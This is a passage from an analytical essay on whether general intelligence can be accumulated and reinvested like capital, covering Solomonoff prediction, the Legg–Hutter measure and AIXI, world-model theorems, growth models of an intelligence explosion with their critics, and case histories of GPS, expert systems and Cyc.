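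If the source follows a fixed rule, this predictor makes at most K errors, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. Whenever the predictor is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that predicted the wrong answer, and the predictor discards those programs. After m errors, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2<sup>−m</sup>. The predictor never discards the shortest program for the source, which has weight 2<sup>−K</sup>, so m can't be larger than K.

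If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors in a billion predictions. A similar result covers sources that involve chance. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the total squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is at most the complexity of the true distribution.

This is a very strong kind of generality, since one method learns every source that a computer could simulate. The result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because the method gives simple sources more weight. Wolpert objects that arguments of this type just assume the weighting they require. He is right, but evidence from real data makes the assumption look reasonable.

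The error bound also applies when a predictor is redeployed. Suppose Solomonoff's predictor is run on the flood data x and then the hospital data y. It makes at most about K(x) + K(y|x) errors in total, so its guarantee for the hospital data improves only by as much as the two tasks have in common. If they have nothing in common, even an ideal predictor gains no advantage on the hospital data from its earlier work on the flood data.

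Nobody can build this predictor, because it would have to work out what every program does, including programs that run forever without producing anything, and no computer can do that in general. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that every predictor a computer can run also fails on some computable sequence. The proof uses a program that runs the predictor, reads its next guess and outputs the opposite, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A bigger predictor could learn the sequence, but it would fail in the same way on the output of a program slightly longer than itself. Sequences like this may never turn up on a river, so the result rules out a predictor that works on every computable sequence, but not one that works on a wide range of practical problems.

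Solomonoff's guarantees also depend on the reference machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs, because a short program on one machine may be a long one on another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that for prediction, changing machines adds only a constant to the error bound, whatever the length of the sequence. The constant comes from the translator that lets one machine run the other's programs. It doesn't matter in the long run, but if the bound with the translator is 1,000 errors and the hospital has 900 days of records, the predictor could be wrong every day without exceeding the bound.

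### Legg and Hutter's measure

Instrumental intelligence includes planning as well as prediction. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's approach to agents that act, starting from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

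Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that sends it observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to never exceed 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards in all of them, weighted by simplicity. A lower K means a simpler environment, and one with K = 20 counts about a thousand times as much as one with K = 30.

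Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. They rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and mostly repeats whatever worked. AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's weighting with perfect planning, gets the highest possible score. Both AIXI and the measure are incomputable. Legg and Joel Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

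Υ rewards breadth, but like the common score for forecasts, a high value doesn't show that one capacity produced it. A huge collection of unrelated tricks could score as high as a single learning ability that works almost everywhere.

The choice of reference machine also matters far more for planning than for prediction. Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that makes AIXI start out almost certain that departing from a fixed course of action will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to that course as long as it expects even a little reward from it, so it never learns that its belief is false. Its intelligence can be close to the minimum when measured with a more ordinary reference machine. They also showed that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine under which that behaviour counts as almost as intelligent as possible.

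Prediction avoids this problem because a predictor receives the right answer whatever it predicted. An agent receives only the consequences of the actions it took, so its bad starting assumptions can last forever. More exploration would help, but the thorough explorer that Leike and Hutter discuss has to try actions that are, by its own estimates, very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The mathematical case for a general planner is therefore weaker than the case for a general predictor.

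### Hutter on ceilings and speed

Universal intelligence has a maximum, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers what this means for an intelligence explosion. He imagines a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, where a player with a perfect strategy can't improve, however much computing power it gains. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. No practical computer could finish that search, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

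If Υ is the right measure, intelligence in the real world has an upper limit, as it does in chess. An agent could keep accumulating intelligence, but its score would never exceed AIXI's. Hutter writes that, at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

However, Hutter also shows that the ceiling depends on the choice of scale. If the maximum is 1, converting each score I to 1/(1 − I) turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. The new scale has no maximum, although the agents are the same. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but he notes that a tiny lead on a bounded scale might still decide which agent survives, as split seconds decide races. He also doubts that people are close to the maximum, though he doesn't rule it out. A ceiling therefore limits an agent's score, but the agent's power over the world might still grow enormously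 before it reaches that ceiling.

Hutter separates this question from speed. If an agent and its surroundings both run faster by the same factor, the agent makes the same decisions and can't tell that anything has changed. If only the agent speeds up, it can think for longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less new information for each hour of thought. If the flood system's computers became a thousand times faster, the system could compare far more scenarios between gauge readings, but the readings would still arrive once an hour, and eventually there might be nothing more to learn from each one.

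He doesn't claim that the boundary between speed and intelligence is sharp. Some planning programs give better answers the longer they run, while many learning programs level off, so the benefit of extra computing power depends on the method. Faster chips therefore can't simply be counted as more intelligence when comparing intelligence with capital. A flood system that earned enough to double its computing power might benefit more from spending the money on gauges.

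### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Υ covers every computable environment at once, whereas *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers a single environment. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can reach many different goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

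A goal is a list of sub-goals to complete in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)p, where p is the probability that the best possible agent would achieve that goal and δ is this agent's failure rate.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch what it does can reconstruct the environment's probabilities without looking inside the agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reconstructed value differs from P by at most

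√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and about 0.07 at depth 101. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have quite accurate knowledge. The bound is less helpful for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 101 could be as much as 0.015, which is larger than P, so a competent agent might not know that the event can happen.

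The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an agent operates a sluice gate, and we want to know how often opening the gate lowers the river. We ask the agent to open the gate 100 times and give it two ways to succeed: the river falls at most 60 times, or it falls more than 60 times. The agent must commit to one with its first action, and its choice shows which outcome is more likely. If we repeat this with other thresholds, the agent's choice changes near the true frequency.

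Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. They also tested their reconstruction on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the reconstruction's average error was still low and shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe and to less general agents.

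These results suggest that knowledge gained in pursuing one goal can be reused for another. A model of how the river responds to the gates is useful for protecting the town, generating electricity or keeping the fish alive, and a planner who has the model can work towards a new goal without more experience of the river. The proof requires competence at only a small set of simple goals, so learning those could in principle supply enough knowledge for all the rest. Within one environment, then, there is some support for the idea of a common stock of knowledge that agents with opposite goals would all want.

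But Richens and colleagues stress that they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, and that the agent may not use it for planning. Extracting the model and planning with it could still take a great deal of computing, so the theorem doesn't show that the accumulated resource is easy to reinvest.

The theorem also does not support redeployment to a new environment. The agent has learned the river's probabilities, and the hospital's are different. Even a small change on the river could make the agent's predictions wrong. Suppose a siren sounds whenever the water passes a certain level. An agent could learn that the siren and the high water always occur together, and plan perfectly, without knowing which causes the other. If an engineer then disconnected the siren, an agent that believed the siren caused the high water would expect the water to stay low. Richens and colleagues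 combine their theorem with an earlier one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The theorem applies only to an agent that is already competent at long-range goals both on rivers and in hospitals, even if we treat the two as parts of the same world and moving between them as only a change of goal. Such an agent would contain a model of hospitals because it had learned about hospitals. The real world also doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions very well, since its probabilities change and a demolished hospital can't return to its earlier state.

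## Growth models in which intelligence is reinvested

Even an agent with an accurate model of its environment might have no good way to use that model to become more intelligent. Researchers mostly study reinvestment with growth models, which are equations that relate how fast a system's intelligence increases to how intelligent it already is.

### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the growth of a system's intelligence with one equation:

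Rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. If engineers put in 10 units of effort a year and each extra unit of intelligence takes 5, the system gains 2 units a year.

At first, people do all the work of improving the system. Once the system can help, its contribution might rise in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes growth even faster.

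The table shows how much growth depends on the exponent p in a simple example. Suppose that intelligence, I, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.5 × I<sup>p</sup> a year. Each row uses a different p, but the initial rate is always 0.5 a year.

| Exponent p | Growth per year | I after 1 year | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × I<sup>0.5</sup> | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.5 × I | 1.6 | 148 |
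| 1.5 | 0.5 × I<sup>1.5</sup> | 1.8 | infinite at the end of year 4 |

The exponent determines the outcome, although the four systems are still similar after one year. With an exponent of 1, doubling a system's intelligence doubles its yearly gain. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling intelligence multiplies the gain by only about 1.4, and with 1.5, by about 2.8. The starting speed matters less. If growth in the last row began at 0.25 a year instead of 0.5, intelligence would still become infinite, but in year eight.

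Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* sorts Bostrom's cases by this exponent. When the system does nearly all the work of improving itself, the exponent is 1 if recalcitrance is constant, lower if recalcitrance rises and higher if it falls.

### Yudkowsky on returns

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked much the same question in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

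He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction grows only if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. The speed at which returns arrive can therefore matter as much as their size.

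Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, perhaps because each further gain takes exponentially more work. For example, if a system gets back only the natural logarithm of the work it puts in, 1,000 units of work return about 6.9. Adding those 6.9 units to the next 1,000 raises the return by less than 0.01. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the world economy gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, because the system can rewrite its own software without waiting for new chip factories.

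Yudkowsky expects large returns, and his main evidence is the evolution of the human brain. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he infers that improvements to the brain weren't becoming drastically harder to find. He argues that if steady pressure from natural selection could produce these gains, a mind that applied more and more pressure to itself as it improved should improve faster and faster. He calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He also considers whether part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees was a one-time gain from when our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge.

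In computer chess, better algorithms brought much higher returns than faster hardware over the same years. Exponentially more computing power for the same program produces only a steady rise in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, whereas the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor at 2.4 billion operations per second.

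Yudkowsky's third case is computer chips. Intel spent exponentially more money and researcher-hours on each generation, but the chips improved even faster than the spending rose, while the engineers' brains stayed the same speed. He imagines researchers who run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the second takes 9, the third takes 4.5, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe these figures, but he thinks research would go much faster if researchers could use its results to speed up their own thinking.

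Yudkowsky warns against looking for one "grand law" of returns in such a list, because the cases concern different kinds of investment. The cases are also limited because the improvement came mostly from outside the system. Natural selection improved the brains, programmers improved the chess programs and engineers improved the chips. These histories provide some evidence about how recalcitrance changes as a system gets better, but they don't show whether the better system would have been any good at improving itself, and a chess program clearly wouldn't have been.

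### Benthall on recalcitrance

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that recalcitrance may well rise with intelligence. If some improvements are harder to find than others, a system will probably make the easy ones first. He therefore lets both terms of Bostrom's fraction, optimization power and recalcitrance, rise linearly with intelligence.

In the earlier example, the system would now grow at 0.5I ÷ (0.5 + 0.5I) a year. Its growth still starts at 0.5 a year but never exceeds 1, however intelligent it becomes. After ten years its intelligence reaches about 8.8, compared with 148 when recalcitrance stays constant. The system keeps reinvesting and improving, but its growth is close to linear, not explosive.

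This shows only what would happen if recalcitrance rose in that way. To argue that it does rise, Benthall looks at prediction, since a system that predicts badly will do most other things badly. He assumes that a good predictor follows Bayes' theorem, starting with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and raising or lowering it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Such a predictor could improve in four ways.

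| Factor | Possible improvement | Benthall's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Calculate the new probabilities more exactly | A perfect calculation |
| Speed | Find a faster way to calculate them | The maximum speed of the hardware |
| Prior | Start with better probabilities | The system cannot improve it intelligently |
| Data | Collect more informative observations | None, but the difficulty depends on the environment |

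Benthall concludes that a system can improve only a little by rewriting its own algorithms. To improve further, it would need more hardware and better data, both of which depend on the world around it. If they become harder to obtain as the system improves, recalcitrance rises and growth slows.

His limits on accuracy and speed are real, but we can't infer from them how close any system is to reaching them. A flood model that takes an hour to run might be 1% slower than the best possible program or a million times slower. A chess program can keep improving for a very long time without any new data. Recalcitrance might be low for most of the way to these limits, even if it is infinite once a system reaches them.

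The claim about the prior matters most for the comparison with capital. Suppose the flood system has studied 20 rivers in a region, and 18 of them rose within a day of heavy rain. If it started by treating every possible proportion of such rivers as equally likely, it should now give a new river in the region a (18 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) chance of doing the same, or about 86%. Before it studied any rivers, its estimate would have been 50%. The system has not yet observed the new river, so 86% is its prior for that river, and its work on the other 20 rivers made that prior better.

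Benthall can reply that the improvement came from data. He defines the prior as whatever bias the system did not learn from data, so by definition learning can't change it. That is consistent, but it makes the claim much less important, because the fixed prior is only the one the system had before it learned anything. For every later task, what the system learned from earlier tasks can serve the same purpose as a prior, and this is one way in which intelligence could accumulate and be redeployed. It won't always help, since a system that relied on the 86% would misjudge a river with a large dam.

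Benthall has a good argument that a system can't improve its predictions indefinitely by thinking in isolation, but few versions of the intelligence explosion require it to. Yudkowsky had already objected to a similar proof about isolated programs, arguing that a real system could earn money, rent computers or build better chips. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive, and he recommends that people worried about AI pay more attention to who can access and store data.

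### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have studied rising recalcitrance for decades under another name: ideas get harder to find. Several recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only about 1.5 times. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

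To apply this to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the computing power, C, is fixed. Research effort is then L = C × A, so doubling the efficiency of the software has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

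dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises as the software improves if r = λ/β is greater than 1, and falls if r is less than 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls r the "returns to research", and uses "software-only singularity" for the accelerating growth that follows when r exceeds 1 and the stock of computers is fixed.

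Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the larger AI workforce gets 1.52 times as much research done, but each percentage gain takes 1.41 times as much research because ideas are harder to find. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7%. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, each percentage gain takes 1.68 times as much research, and the growth rate falls by about 10%. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so that alone doesn't determine whether growth speeds up.

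Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, so in the first case his r would be 1.1, not 1.2. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β.

Progress could be fast even with an r below 1, because research effort could grow for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes an estimate of 3.1 for β in the whole US economy, assuming no duplication, which makes r about 0.3. Yet it calculates that rapid growth in the number of AI researchers could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade. With an r of 0.3, the economy couldn't sustain that pace through better ideas alone, but it could if people kept building computers.

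Ord points out that this is really a model of an efficiency explosion, because the AI researchers in it become more numerous but not more intelligent. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this is a serious defect, because the model implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

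Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Each has its own returns parameter, and growth keeps speeding up only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Generality therefore matters in this model, because a system has to become good at all the kinds of work AI research involves.

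The models show which quantities to measure but don't supply their values. Before Jones's equation, people could argue about whether ideas get harder to find without noticing that they needed to compare λ with β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that good estimates for frontier AI are difficult to obtain, and Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion in 49% of cases, which gives little indication of whether one would occur.

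### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI might approach the human level. He denies that we have good reason to expect AI's growth to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. In the version of Bostrom's model in which recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows a thousandfold in under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs unusually strong evidence.

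He uses population growth to caution that growth may not continue along a curve that fitted the past well. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Much of Thorstad's case rests on ideas getting harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He says that using AI researchers wouldn't help because the remaining ideas are themselves harder to find.

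Thorstad applies the same argument to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bostrom had argued for falling recalcitrance by supposing that computing capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that hardware's recalcitrance was rising.

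Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow. He defines recalcitrance, as Bostrom does, as the effort needed for one more unit, whereas Bloom's figure is for one more doubling. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The last doubling added about a million times as many transistors as the first, for 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. In the economists' terms, research effort doubled about four times, against 21 for transistor counts, which makes r about 5. Ideas about chips got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to prevent acceleration if chips had been doing the research.

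Thorstad's objection that intelligence isn't the same as hardware is stronger. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. He cites studies of chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields in which exponential increases in computing power led to only linear improvements in performance. If intelligence follows that pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

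Ord makes a point that weakens this argument, though he doesn't name Thorstad. The Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chess programs have therefore improved linearly on one natural scale and exponentially on another, and we can't tell from chess which scale measures intelligence.

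The growth models also depend on the choice of scale, as Hutter's ceiling did. If we replaced I in the earlier example with its logarithm, the exponential growth would become linear. Ord shows that if growth reaches infinity at some date on one scale, it also does so on the logarithmic scale. The shape of any slower growth depends on the scale. For reinvestment, the natural scale is how much the system speeds up research, which neither Elo points nor transistor counts measure.

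Thorstad also discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Turing differed only a little from an average person in his ability to design things, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, can't show that the pattern will last. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. The second reply seems to me more important, and it doesn't assume diminishing returns.

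*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) partly answers Thorstad's pessimism about research. It concludes that unexpectedly difficult research is "very unlikely" to block explosive economic growth, because cheap computing could still add huge numbers of AI workers. But this conclusion is about the size of the economy, which could grow explosively even if AI workers never became more intelligent than humans.

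### Bottlenecks and waiting

Thorstad's other main objection is that one slow step can limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on thinking and programming and 20 on an experiment that can't be sped up. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6. If AI does this work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8. The experiment still takes 20 days however fast the AI works, so the speed-up can never exceed five.

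The arithmetic is correct, but the experiments may not always need 20 days. A better researcher might learn as much from 10 days of well-chosen experiments as from 20 days before, and the limit would then be ten. Tadepalli's model includes this kind of substitution for tasks that only people can do. If a fifth of the tasks stay with people and nothing can substitute for them, unlimited AI work multiplies research output by at most five. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that other work can partly replace those tasks, his formula gives a limit of 25 times. Both figures limit the speed of research rather than how far it can eventually go, and even a fivefold speedup would transform the world.

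Ord studies the same problem through what he calls generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. In the equations so far, every tiny improvement starts helping immediately. But real systems improve in steps, and a new model can't help with research until somebody has trained it.

If the system with exponent 1.5 in the earlier table can upgrade itself only once a year, its intelligence at the end of year four is about 8.8 instead of infinite. It still grows faster than any exponential and reaches about 25 million after ten years, but it never becomes infinite. Ord proves that, however large the improvements are, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time.

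He thinks this is very unlikely. An AI can rewrite the instructions around a model in seconds, but the gains from such changes probably run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips could take decades. Ord suggests that growth might accelerate while AI shortens these delays, settle into a very fast exponential once the delays stop shrinking, and finally level off near some ceiling. The physical limits Thorstad describes would then matter mainly at the end. Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, but we can't infer from this how much better the software could become.

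### Other uses of the same intelligence

All these models assume that the system uses its intelligence to improve itself. Hoffman points out that this requires self-improvement to be the fastest route to more intelligence. The flood system could rewrite its own software, or it could sell forecasts and buy more computers with the money. If trade brings faster progress, the system's growth depends on the rest of the economy, and it is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else.

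Hoffman works this out with a model in which intelligence depends on S<sup>α</sup>H<sup>β</sup>, where S is software that the AI improves itself and H is hardware that it buys. (This β is unrelated to the one in Jones's equation.) The AI does best if it spends α/(α + β) of its effort on software and the rest on earning money for hardware. If software and hardware count equally, it should spend half its effort earning money, whatever the price of hardware. If software counts three times as much, it should spend a quarter. In this model, an AI that only improved its software would gain intelligence more slowly than one that also earned money for hardware.

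Whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends partly on secrecy, because algorithms that every developer can use don't give any of them a large lead. If developers keep their algorithms secret and these account for most of the progress, the result looks more like the self-improving system that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe.

The more general an AI's intelligence is, the more its owners give up by using it only to improve AI. They would give up nothing if it were good only at AI research, but a more general AI could also be used for medicine, engineering or trade. Owners would forgo those uses if they expected a large enough return later, as investors do with other capital, though they might also want some of the profits now.

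*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates how much of the AI workforce would have to be diverted from research to prevent an explosion. Diverting a fixed share, even 90%, only slows the explosion, because the remaining researchers still multiply as the software improves, so the share has to keep rising. With r at about 1.4, growth drops to an ordinary exponential if other work takes 47% of the AI workforce by the time AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable.

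## Case histories from computing: general problem solvers, expert systems and tools that make tools

The exponents in growth models have to come from outside evidence, so people who disagree about reinvestment often argue from the history of computing. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried several times to build a program that would work on any subject, or one that would improve itself. The attempts are easier to compare if we ask what people reused in each: the computers, the method or the skill.

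### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept its reasoning separate from its subject matter. GPS reasoned in a loop. It compared the present state with the goal, found a difference, and picked an operator (a permitted move) that usually reduced that kind of difference. If GPS couldn't apply the operator to the present state, it set a subgoal of changing the state so that it could, and ran the same loop on the subgoal.

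*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a short summary of the theory, includes an example of GPS working on a logic problem. With words substituted for the problem's letters, GPS must turn "The river is high, and if the gate isn't open then the town floods" into "The town floods or the gate is open, and the river is high", using only a fixed list of rules for rewriting sentences.

1. The river comes first in one sentence and last in the other. GPS applies the rule for swapping the two sides of an "and", which moves the river to the end.
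2. The first half still contains "if … then" where the goal has "or". GPS tries a rule that doesn't apply to "if … then" sentences. To use it, GPS would first have to remove the "if … then", and since this subgoal is no easier than the problem it started with, GPS drops it.
3. GPS tries another rule, which turns "if not A then B" into "A or B". The sentence is now "The gate is open or the town floods, and the river is high".
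4. The two sides of the "or" are in the wrong order. GPS swaps them, finds no remaining difference and stops.

Nothing in the loop is specific to logic. George Ernst and Newell reported in a 1969 book that GPS had worked on eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The method was therefore general to that extent, and people reused it.

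However, for every new task a person had to give GPS the possible states, the operators, the differences that mattered and which operators reduced which differences. For the Tower of Hanoi, the person also had to rank the differences so that GPS would deal with the largest disc first. Anyone who can write that list has already solved much of the puzzle. A hospital manager who wanted GPS to plan nursing shifts would have to specify which changes to a rota fix which kinds of shortage, and that is most of what a good planner knows.

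GPS also kept nothing from one task to the next, so solving puzzles did not make it better at later ones. It never got far beyond puzzles, because the number of possible move sequences in realistic problems grows too fast for such a loosely guided search.

### Expert systems and the knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford took nearly the opposite approach. From 1965 they built DENDRAL, which works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum show how many structures remained possible for one compound, C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>43</sub>N, as DENDRAL's builders gave it more knowledge.

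| Source of knowledge added | Structures still possible |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

First principles, the most general chemical knowledge in the table, removed only about a sixth of the remaining candidates. The rules for reading one kind of instrument removed all the rest. But these rules were added together with a new measurement of the molecule, so the last row shows the combined effect of knowledge and data.

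MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections, also had a very simple reasoning procedure. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion through every rule that could support it. Its builders later removed the medical rules and offered the empty program, EMYCIN, to people working on other problems. One group used it to interpret tests of lung function. The reasoning procedure was easy to reuse, but the lung specialists had to supply new rules.

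Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded from such cases that a program performs a complex task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", which they called the knowledge principle. They thought only a small part of this knowledge could apply across domains without losing most of its power. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that about as many more would take a program much of the way to expertise.

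If they were right, most of an expert system's intelligence was what Becker called specific capital. Lenat and Feigenbaum report that people joined expert systems together, hoping the combination would be worth more than its parts, but it wasn't, because each program had simplified the world in its own way. A factory scheduling program might treat a milling machine as a single object, either free or busy. If someone drills a hole through the machine's base plate, a person can work out that the machine will still do for large parts but that small ones might fall through. The program can't work this out because it has no way of representing the hole.

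### Cyc

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum concluded that a program also needs broad knowledge. When an engineer's specialist knowledge runs out, she falls back on general electronics, then on common sense, and finally on hitting the device. They estimated that an adult's common knowledge would fit into fewer than a million frames, which are structured entries for single concepts, and that writing them would take about two person-centuries of work, 50 million dollars and a decade. Lenat had already started this work in 1984 with a project called Cyc.

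Cyc was meant to test whether knowledge can be reinvested in learning. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn, but that every program so far had known too little to show this effect. People would therefore have to write the first large body of knowledge by hand. The system would then learn faster by reading, and once it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would continue by doing its own research.

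Cyc's first stage never ended. Eleven years into the project, Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms, from which the program had inferred millions more. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to reach about 30 million assertions, which was ten times the planned labour and four times the planned cost. The breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting didn't come.

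These figures imply that the project produced roughly 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 assertions per person-year over its whole history. If the two counts are comparable, four decades of accumulated knowledge made the staff perhaps 50% more productive, far less than the acceleration Lenat expected.

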